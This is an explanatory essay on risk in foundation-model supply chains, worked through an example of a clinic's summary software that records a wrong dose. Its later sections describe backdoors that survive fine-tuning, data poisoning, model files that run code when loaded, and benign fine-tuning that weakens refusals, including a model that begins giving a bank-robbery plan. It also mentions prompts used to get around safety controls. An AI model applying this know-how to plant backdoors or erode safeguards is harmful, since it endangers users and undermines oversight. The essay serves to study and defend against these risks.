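# Foundation Models in AI Supply Chains: Identifying Risk, Allocating It, and Reviewing Outputs

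## How a foundation model reaches users through several companies

A foundation model is an artificial-intelligence (AI) model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, which generate text, though others work with images, speech or protein sequences. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that these models are incomplete in themselves and serve as a common base on which others build. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models", and Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, treats the two categories as similar and sometimes overlapping.

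Often one company trains a foundation model, others host it, adapt it and build it into products, and yet another uses one of those products. An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components (data, models, hosting, software) that together produce an AI product. "Upstream" means nearer to the origin of a component, and "downstream" means nearer to the person who uses the product or is affected by its output. Each company sees and controls only part of the result, which makes it hard to foresee what may go wrong, trace a failure to its source and settle who should pay for it. One proposed safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the model's output before it takes effect and can correct or stop it.

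### A clinic's summary with the wrong dose

A clinic might use software to summarise doctors' visits. This extends an example in *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), in which an app company fine-tunes another organisation's language model on data from two hospitals. The version here involves five companies.

| Company | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Developer | Trains the foundation model |
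| Cloud company B | Host | Runs the model on its computers and sells access to it |
| Vendor C | Integrator | Fine-tunes the model on medical text, writes instructions for it and connects it to a collection of documents |
| Records company D | Integrator | Builds C's service into the software that holds patients' records |
| Clinic E | Deployer | Uses the software to summarise visits |

A doctor at clinic E prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug. A speech-recognition program turns the conversation into text, and D's software sends the text to C's service. That service adds its instructions and some documents and sends everything to the model on B's computers. The model's summary returns by the same route to the patient's record, which now lists the dose as 50 milligrams.

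The role names in the table are not universal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as distinguishing providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. None of these categories clearly fits a company that only hosts the model, such as B. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the company that adapts the model the "deployer", so C would be the deployer here and a clinic like E would be a professional user. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, does include cloud companies. The law firm Freshfields explains that they belong to the guidance's first group, the suppliers of inputs, along with data providers, hardware makers and investors.

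The wrong dose is a hazard, a possible source of damage, from the moment it enters the record. If the patient takes 50 milligrams and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Risk is the chance of the harm combined with its size. Identifying risk means finding hazards before harm occurs and tracing their source afterwards. C might run its service on a few hundred recorded visits and compare the doses, or engineers might discover after a patient is harmed that the documents included an outdated dosing sheet. Allocating risk means deciding who must prevent such an error and who pays if it hurts someone.

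Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the other. Everyone may agree that the dosing sheet came from C, even though a contract leaves the cost with E. If E agreed in advance to bear every loss from a faulty summary, the parties know who pays even if they don't know what went wrong. The OECD guidance also separates the two tasks, identifying adverse impacts in its second step and addressing remediation in its sixth.

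Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, likewise asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds on separate questions: how severe each risk is, who is most vulnerable to it, and who is responsible for addressing it. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Those ratings concern risks to society at large, some of them catastrophic, so they do not show who should answer for one clinic's error. The study's definition of responsibility is more useful here because it covers who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. In the clinic these may well be different parties. Lab A may be best able to make the model handle numbers reliably, while E owes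 the patient the duty of care.

### How each company changes the output

Lab A begins with pre-training, which exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This stage produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Clinic E buys a system rather than a model alone. The report defines a system as one or more models together with the other components that make them usable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

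Hosting means storing the model on computers and running it for customers. Customers usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies, so C can use A's model without holding a copy. B controls the machines and the connection, and may also be able to change how the model runs, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save computing power. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) includes such efficiency measures among the components that can shape a system's behaviour after training. If A publishes its weights for anyone to download, C can run the model on its own or rented machines and control the hosting itself.

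Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. C might use several thousand visit transcripts, each paired with a doctor's summary. The integrator usually chooses the examples but rarely controls the whole process. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as co-creation, in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the computing infrastructure, for which it charges, and the downstream company contributes data and expertise from its own field.

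A system prompt is a standing instruction, in ordinary language, that the model receives before any message from a user. It does not change the model's weights. C's prompt might tell the model to list medicines under a separate heading and to copy each dose exactly as the doctor spoke it. Most system prompts seem similarly mundane. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found mainly operational detail, with much less about values or what to refuse. Prompts that vendors had published themselves showed the same pattern.

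The integrator usually writes the system prompt, but other parties' instructions also guide the model. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" that ranks the developer's baseline rules first, then the instructions of application builders and deployers, then users' own preferences. Training teaches the model to prioritize the higher layers, but only imperfectly, and the paper reports contradictory claims in 287 research papers about what such instructions can achieve. C's instruction to copy doses exactly may therefore make errors rarer, but it can't guarantee that none occur.

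With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. C's service might fetch a dosing sheet or the patient's previous summaries. Retrieval can supply facts that are newer than the model's training data or private to the clinic. The integrator normally controls the search, but the documents may belong to someone else, in this case D or E. If one of them is out of date, the model still receives it.

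An AI agent is a model with software that lets it pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or another company's service. A more ambitious version of the clinic's product might also check the patient's allergies and draft the prescription. The integrator generally decides which tools to offer, and the deployer may switch some of them off, but the agent chooses among them as it works. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent might even search for a suitable service and select it during the task. The companies in the chain can then change from one request to the next, so C could not list in advance every company whose software will contribute to a given summary.

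### The chain as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues model the supply chain as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of edges, or arrows between nodes. Each node is a component, such as a dataset or a model. An edge runs from one node to another when someone uses the first to obtain the second, and the first is then a parent of the second. A node's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and the node is a descendant of each of them.

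The clinic's summary can be drawn as a graph with ten nodes and nine arrows. An arrow runs from Lab A's training data to A's base model. Arrows from the base model and from C's fine-tuning data lead to C's medical model. That model, C's system prompt and C's document collection are the three parents of C's summarising service, which is the parent of D's software. Arrows also run to the summary from D's software and from the recording of the visit. The summary therefore has two parents and seven more distant ancestors, and of these nine components the clinic supplied only the recording.

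B owns no node in this drawing, although every summary passes through its computers. Hopkins and colleagues restrict their analysis to models and datasets and leave computing power for later work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by making organisations the nodes. Under its definition, one organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities. The clinic's chain becomes a line, A → B → C → D → E, in which D is E's only parent and quite possibly the only one of the four that E could name.

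Real supply chains usually branch, because a model can serve many customers and a product can draw on many suppliers. For example, Lab A might sell to hundreds of vendors besides C, and C might send long visits to A's model and short ones to a cheaper rival. Access is also often indirect. One entry in the dataset of Cen and colleagues records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Some companies also fill several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. If a company does everything in-house, which is the first arrangement Brown describes, the chain consists of a single organisation.

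Supply chains can also loop. Suppose E's doctors correct the summaries and C uses the corrected versions in its next round of fine-tuning. E now supplies C, while C's service still reaches E through D, so each of the three companies is both upstream and downstream of the others. A wider loop forms when businesses publish text written by a language model and the model's developer later collects that text from the web as training data.

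A clinic's software may now depend on many companies, but early machine-learning teams did nearly everything themselves. According to Hopkins and colleagues, data was among the first things teams began to get from outside, because collecting and labelling thousands or millions of examples is expensive. Researchers began to share datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and commercial labelling services followed. Transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning, then let people start from a model someone else had trained. The shift accelerated after 2022, when generative models appeared that a business could adapt without training one from scratch.

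Cost explains much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A vendor of clinical software could hardly recover that from clinics, whereas A can spread it over customers in every industry. But A probably has no doctors' transcripts and no staff who know what a cardiologist wants from a summary. Specialisation saves both companies money, but it also makes C dependent on A. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that an application built around the quirks of one model may be costly to move to another. If A raised its prices, C could switch only after fine-tuning a new model, rewriting its prompts and retesting the whole service.

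### A map of the real network

To map the network of organisations, Cen and colleagues started from 36 major model providers, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and the chip company Nvidia. For each provider, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of partnerships, investments, licences and similar deals. A language model then extracted every relationship it found between two parties in the resulting collection of over 13,000 documents. The team merged variant names, dropped organisations with fewer than three records and counted each tie at most once a month, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The extraction seems reliable. In a random sample of 50 relationships, the researchers confirmed 45 against the source in every respect they checked, could not check four, and found one that the model had labelled as proposed although it was already established.

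Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. A separate ranking by position in the supply chain puts the chip manufacturer TSMC furthest upstream, and government agencies and companies such as Uber near the downstream end.

The team used several measures of concentration, counting only established ties between companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 when a single company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. Its reciprocal is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index.

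| Ties counted | Companies | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The best-connected tenth of companies hold four fifths of the ties in the network, and computing and models are more concentrated than data. Concentration has tended to rise since the end of 2023, even as more companies have joined. Products that look independent may therefore depend on the same few suppliers and fail together.

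The exact figures deserve some caution because they count reported ties, not money. A pair of companies is counted once for each month in which a document reports a tie between them, so Microsoft and OpenAI, with reported ties in 48 months, weigh far more than two firms whose large contract made the news once. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show still higher concentration. However, the choice of seed companies probably makes the measured concentration too high, because every search contained the name of one of the 36, which makes it almost certain that those companies turn up with many ties. This dataset cannot show which effect is larger.

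The map includes no private deals, and the searches were in English. Coverage decreases with distance from the seeds. In the clinic's chain, the map would very likely include A and B. It might include D, if D is large enough to announce its partnerships, but it would probably omit a small vendor like C or a single clinic like E.

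## What each company can know about the others' components

An outdated dosing sheet might sit in C's document collection for months before a patient takes the wrong dose. C could find it by checking its own files. D knows that C supplies the summaries but may not know that C's service looks up documents, and E may never have heard of C. A company in such a chain usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and sometimes which companies those deal with. Accountability researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of the chain.

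The horizon limits what companies can know both up and down the chain. A knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but not that a clinic relies on the output for doses. E knows exactly what its doctors do with a summary, but almost nothing about the model. Estimating the risk of a wrong dose requires both kinds of knowledge, and often no company in the chain has both.

Even direct partners see only part of what the other does. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts, points out that each organisation in the chain sees only the instructions it added itself. Suppose B added an instruction to keep replies short, while C's prompt asks for every dose. C would notice only that some doses were missing.

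### How many steps a company can see

Hopkins and colleagues give this limit a formal version. Suppose the owner of a component knows every ancestor of that component up to m steps upstream, and every arrow between those ancestors. Hidden interactions are the interactions between ancestors more than m steps away. In the clinic's graph, the summary's nine ancestors lie at these distances:

| Steps from the summary | Components |
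|---|---|
| 1 | D's software; E's recording of the visit |
| 2 | C's summarising service |
| 3 | C's medical model; C's system prompt; C's document collection |
| 4 | A's base model; C's fine-tuning data |
| 5 | A's training data |

With m = 1, clinic E knows about two of the nine components, D's software and its own recording. Raising m to 2 adds only C's service. E then knows that C exists and can ask it questions, but the document collection with the outdated sheet is still one step too far away. The count depends on what the graph's nodes represent. If they are companies, E knows only about D when m = 1, learns about C when m = 2, and would need m = 4 to learn about A.

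A hidden interaction could arise if some of C's fine-tuning transcripts came from a public collection that A had already used. Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar case and warn that the resulting model may be overconfident about material in both datasets, while the downstream company has no reason to watch for this. The graph would then need another arrow, from A's training data to C's fine-tuning data. E would need m = 5 to see this arrow. C would need only m = 2 because its medical model is much closer, but A would still have to reveal what it trained on.

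Companies can also miss loops longer than m steps. The loop through the doctors' corrections has three steps (E to C to D and back to E), so with m = 2, E may not realise that its own corrections are shaping the summaries it receives.

The number m is a rather generous measure of knowledge, because it counts only whether a company knows that a component exists and what it connects to. D can know that C's service exists without knowing how often it gets a dose wrong. m is also likely to differ between suppliers. A clinic that asks D the right question might learn that the base model comes from A but hear nothing about C's documents.

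Outsiders do not know much more about the supply chain than the companies in it do. Cen and colleagues found roughly 9,700 organisations, but more than half appeared in only one or two records.

### Why nobody mentioned the hazard

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes three reasons why a company at the end of the chain may be unaware of a hazard. Disclosure helps with some of these more than others.

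Sometimes a supplier knows of the hazard but doesn't disclose it, most likely to keep commercial information confidential. For example, A's engineers may have found that the model occasionally adds a zero to a number in a long transcript. Disclosure can fix this kind of ignorance if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. If A told C, C could add a simple program that compares every dose in the summary with the transcript.

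In other cases no supplier knows. For example, the model may make the mistake only with a drug released last year, and nobody has tried it on that drug. A can't disclose what it hasn't found, so the remedy is more testing. Disclosure still helps a little, because if A publishes a list of what it tested, C can see what is missing.

A hazard may also arise only when components are combined. Suppose D's software shortens long transcripts to save money, and C's prompt instructs the model to fill in a missing dose from the dosing sheet. A doctor says "5 milligrams" at the very end of a long visit, the software drops that sentence, and the model supplies the usual 50 milligrams from the sheet. Neither a complete description of D's software nor one of C's prompt would reveal the hazard on its own. If C and D exchanged descriptions, a careful engineer might work it out, but testing the assembled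 product on long visits is more reliable, and A, B and C may never have seen that product.

### Documentation for the next company

Developers usually disclose information about a model in a document that accompanies it. A model card describes a model, its intended uses, test results and known limits, and a system card does the same for a whole system. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends such cards for reporting risks to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. It accepts that a developer may leave security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can still see them. EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation on what a model can and cannot do.

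Such documents work best between a company and its direct customer. A's card describes only the base model. Unless C tests the service it builds on that model and writes a card for it, D will have an accurate description of the model but not of the service it is buying. Warnings can also get lost. If A's card rules out medical use without a doctor's check, the clinic will learn this only if C and D both pass it on.

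A bill of materials is meant to help with longer chains. In manufacturing, it is a list of the parts in a product, and software companies now make similar lists of the programs their products contain. A bill of materials for AI would add the base model, the datasets and perhaps the prompts, each with its version and supplier. If C gave D such a list and D included it in its own, E could see components as far upstream as A's model. If someone then discovered a fault in a particular version of that model, E could check at once whether it was affected.

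However, E could not learn from the list how often the software gets a dose wrong. C might also refuse to name its data sources, which competitors would like to know. If an agent picks its services during a task, the maker could complete the list only after the task.

### What developers publish

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information about a company's flagship model or its practices. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases, and the companies could then contest the result. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

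The average score in the previous edition, from 2024, was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But the two averages are hard to compare, because the 2025 edition introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. The sample also changed, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, against 14 the year before. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

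The individual indicators are more useful to an integrator like C than the total:

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| The risks considered during development | 9 |
| Other models from which this one derives | 7 |
| The amount of training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |
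| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Most developers will tell C which risks they considered, but fewer than a third report what they found when they tested for them. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks may increase the chance of a lawsuit. Developers disclose least about training data, scoring an average of 15% on its basic properties, so C would have trouble finding out whether its own transcripts were already in A's data.

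Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to score higher on the index, and they took the top three places, which is mildly encouraging for C. The index counts only public information. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, but a small vendor probably can't negotiate one.

Developers also lack information about their customers. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, report that deployers do not tell them how much they use the models or for what. For several indicators, Wan and colleagues award the point if a developer says that it lacks the information and names the company that holds it. This seems fair, since a developer should not lose points for information that another company withholds. But it means that a developer can score very high and still lack important information about other parts of the chain.

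### Warnings before an incident

Another kind of disclosure, the risk sections of investor filings, allows a comparison between companies that provide AI systems and companies that only use them. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched these filings to reports of harm from AI. They started with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 for which a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information, and human coders checked samples. The researchers then determined whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident began.

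It had for 45% of the incidents. Companies that had supplied the system without using it themselves did best, at 58%. Those in both roles reached 38%, and those that had merely used someone else's system 24%. In the clinic's chain, D would be a provider and E a deployer. The study links incidents only to the provider and deployer of the finished system, not to makers of components such as A's model. Allmendinger and colleagues report that including component makers does not change the results.

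These percentages fit the idea that deployers see less of the hazards, but they measure disclosure rather than knowledge. A company may know about a hazard and leave it out because it seems too small to matter to investors. Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the relevant type of risk before their systems injured workers or failed users, most likely because of the companies' size. A deployer may also rely on a general warning about defective products that never mentions AI. Conversely, a lawyer can write that AI "may produce inaccurate output" even if no one at the company has tested anything. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

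The sample is also skewed toward five companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, which account for 76% of the matched incidents. Tesla had disclosed the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents and Meta for 41%, so the disclosure habits of a few legal departments could explain much of the gap between providers and deployers. The sample excludes privately held companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Few clinics or small vendors file with the Commission, so they are mostly missing too.

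The filers also seem to learn little from incidents. When an incident involved a type of risk that a company had not already disclosed, the company added that risk by its next filing in only 9% of cases.

### Changes without notice

Even if C has read every document and tested its service thoroughly, its knowledge can suddenly go out of date, because other companies control parts of the product while it runs.

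The most ordinary cause is an update. A may replace its model with a version that is better on average but worse at copying numbers. All 13 developers in the transparency index publish a log of changes, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues note that customers may then struggle to ensure they are using the right version.

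C may notice an update and still not be able to undo its effects. Hopkins and colleagues use the term "dispersed control" for cases where upstream companies can change their components in ways that a downstream company cannot reverse by adjusting its own. C could rewrite its prompt or repeat its fine-tuning and still not get the old accuracy back. It would then have to accept the new behaviour or find another supplier.

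The product can also change when A does nothing. A host may lower the precision of the weights, add its own system prompt, or run the model with different software. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found gaps of tens of percentage points between hosts of the same model on harder tasks. Prices varied by a factor of up to 8.8 and did not predict accuracy, so C can't protect itself just by paying more.

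The software that runs a model can by itself change the model's answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored ten percentage points below its reference on school mathematics problems when it ran on a popular program called Ollama, an unusually large drop. Two programs also often gave different answers to many more questions than the difference in their scores suggested, which may matter more to a clinic. For example, two hosts could each copy 98% of doses correctly but fail on different patients, and C would not notice if it compared only the averages.

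Some hosts substitute another model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 24 services from companies that resell access to well-known models. In the survey, 45.8% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. In one case, customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model with public weights. Because these were third-party resellers, the rate is weak evidence about large cloud companies. Even a careful customer may be unable to tell which model or version a host is running. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, acknowledges that the site's team tried to avoid heavily compressed versions but could not always see or control what the hosts served.

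### Testing which model a host serves

C can check B's claim with a statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) that needs only the model's replies. C would send the same prompts many times to B and to a copy of the model that C trusts, such as one it runs itself from A's published weights. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two sets of replies will differ even if the models are identical. The test assesses whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

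To compare two replies, Gao and colleagues line them up and count the positions at which both have the same token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Call this count k. Let y and y′ be two replies from the trusted copy and z and z′ two replies from the host, all to the same prompt. The distance between the two sources, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

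where E stands for the average over many pairs. If the sources are the same, replies from different sources agree as often as replies from one source, and the distance is zero.

For example, on a prompt with a one-token answer, the trusted copy might answer "5" 90% of the time and "50" 10% of the time, while the host's model answers "5" 70% of the time and "50" 30% of the time. Two replies from the trusted copy then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the host's model with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The distance between the two models is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

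The distance between two limited samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are identical. Gao and colleagues therefore draw both samples from the trusted copy, compute the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how large it gets by chance. They flag the host if its distance exceeds 95% of those values, so they will flag about one honest host in twenty.

They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it detected lower precision or a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone, which is a mild form of compression. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within Meta's Llama family, where the probability was about 75% for some pairs. In the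 summer of 2024 the team tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had released.

A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not that they are worse or that the host has cheated. Later work also found the test less reliable than those first results suggest. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied it to smaller models at reduced precision, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of one model at a reputable host, apparently because of software differences.

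System prompts can also cause false alarms. When Wang and colleagues added prompts to five unaltered models, as an honest host might, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases. Wang and colleagues' own method gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. A model's choices are stable, and a prompt seldom changes them. Over 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised false alarms in 7% of cases with added prompts. Whether those alarms are really false depends on what C wants to know, since C would want to be alerted if B's hidden prompt made the model leave out doses.

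A host might also swap the model for only some requests, perhaps at busy times. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by first correcting for settings that shift all the replies, such as the degree of randomness, and then counting the replies that still look very unlikely for the model the host claims to run.

All these methods need a trustworthy reference. If A keeps its weights private, C can use A's own service to check a reseller, but it has no independent reference for checking A. C can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues also propose.

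Clinic E can learn less, because it sees only D's screens and can't send hundreds of prompts to the model. But it could keep a set of recorded visits with known doses, run them through the software every month and count the errors. With enough visits, this might reveal a harmful change anywhere in the chain, though E would still have to ask D who made the change.

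## How risks are inherited, altered and shared along the chain

Suppose the monthly check at clinic E finds that the software sometimes writes 50 milligrams instead of 5. The tendency may come from A's base model and reach the clinic unchanged, or C's fine-tuning may have made it weaker or stronger. It may also arise only from the combination of C's prompt and D's software. If the fault is in A's model, the same error may be occurring at clinics that have never dealt with C or D.

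### Flaws that pass down with a component

When C fine-tunes A's model, it starts from A's weights and often changes them only slightly, so many of the base model's mistakes survive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. One of them, a Meta model that handles images as well as text, was apparently built on an earlier text-only model that was also in the comparison. When both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

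Flawed training data can reach a product in the same way. If A's training text often misstates the usual dose of a drug, A's model may learn the error, and C's model then starts with that error. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) includes bias, privacy leaks and deliberate poisoning among the dataset problems that can harm an application's users. C may not spot such a problem by reading the data. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that behavioural traits can pass to a model through training data that seem unrelated to them.

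An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature. The backdoor may survive C's own fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a model and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task. The hidden behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, against 91.68% for a version without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

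Some flaws lie in the file that holds a model rather than in what the model has learned. One common file format can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that a security database had flagged for this or similar weaknesses. They found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 public applications that used flagged models. Over 5,000 collections of open-source code also referred to flagged models. They found no check of where a model came from in the recurring code patterns they examined.

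These counts measure exposure. A flagged model does nothing until someone loads it, and a reference to it in a program does not show that anyone was attacked. Derivatives also don't always keep the flaw. For example, only some of the 24 fine-tuned descendants of one popular flagged model, a sentiment classifier, kept the unsafe format. A company can remove this hazard by saving its version in a safer format, but it has no similarly simple way to remove a mistake that the model has learned.

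### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an integrator that fine-tunes a model may weaken that training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when the integrator uses harmless data and does not intend to weaken the safeguards.

The most thorough recent test comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with public weights. In most runs, they trained only a small set of added weights on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They repeated each run three times with different random choices, gave every version 288 harmful requests, and had another language model judge whether the answers complied. They counted refusals as weaker if compliance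 rose by at least ten percentage points.

The result depended heavily on the data. For seven of the eight models, the cheap method gave these counts:

| Dataset | Content | Versions with weaker refusals, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 15 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 |
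| MedQA | Medical examination questions | 0 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions with weaker refusals complied with 34% to 59%, and with 54% to 84% when the researchers retrained all the weights. The original model refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to give a plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the mathematics problems.

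The medical row looks reassuring for C, but C's data are transcripts and summaries, which may be more like the general instructions than like examination questions. Repeating the same training with different random choices also changed compliance by up to 26 points, so C can't rely on a single run and would need to test the version it sells.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether refusals weaken because the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less. They trained probes, simple statistical classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request in all 138 versions. At the start of the answer, the gap between the two groups had shrunk to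 a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

The distinction therefore seems to have persisted, but with less influence on the answer. A probe can show what information a model's internal numbers contain, but not whether the model uses it. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the biggest commercial systems. The results also concern refusals, so C cannot use them to judge whether fine-tuning makes dose errors more common.

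Adaptation can also raise risk by making a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that most of the techniques they studied for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from such modifications, perhaps because causation is hard to prove.

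An integrator can also make a model safer. C might fine-tune it on examples in which every dose matches the recording. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a training-free patch for fine-tuned models, intended for companies that reuse other people's models without repeating the original safety training.

### Compression and layered instructions

A host that compresses a model changes its weights without any new training data. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so a host converting from 16 bits to 4 has to round the weights. Most answers may stay the same, but the model could now answer a request it only just refused before, or refuse one it only just answered.

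There is much less evidence on this than on fine-tuning. The differences between hosts described earlier were in accuracy and overall quality, which are weak evidence about refusals. Neumann and Singh observe that researchers mostly study compression and other components one at a time, but offer no measurements of their own. C should repeat its safety tests on the compressed model without assuming that the results will be worse.

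Instructions can alter a hazard without changing the model's weights. Suppose C prompts the model to copy each dose exactly, and D adds an instruction to correct obvious slips of the tongue. Both instructions are sensible, but when a specialist deliberately prescribes an unusually high dose, the model may treat it as a slip and replace it with the usual one.

Neumann and Singh warn that conflicting instructions of this kind could make a model less stable. Williams and colleagues note that people have used prompts to get around safety controls in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even a well-meant prompt can change a model's replies enough to cause the false alarms that Wang and colleagues found when testing a model's identity. This evidence shows that layers can affect risk, but it doesn't establish how often they make an ordinary product more dangerous.

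### The cost of undoing an upstream choice

A component is modular if it can be replaced without changing the rest of the system, as a garage can replace a car's faulty brake. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI components are usually not modular, and compare the result of combining them to a blended soup. For example, once C has fine-tuned A's model, nobody can remove A's contribution from it.

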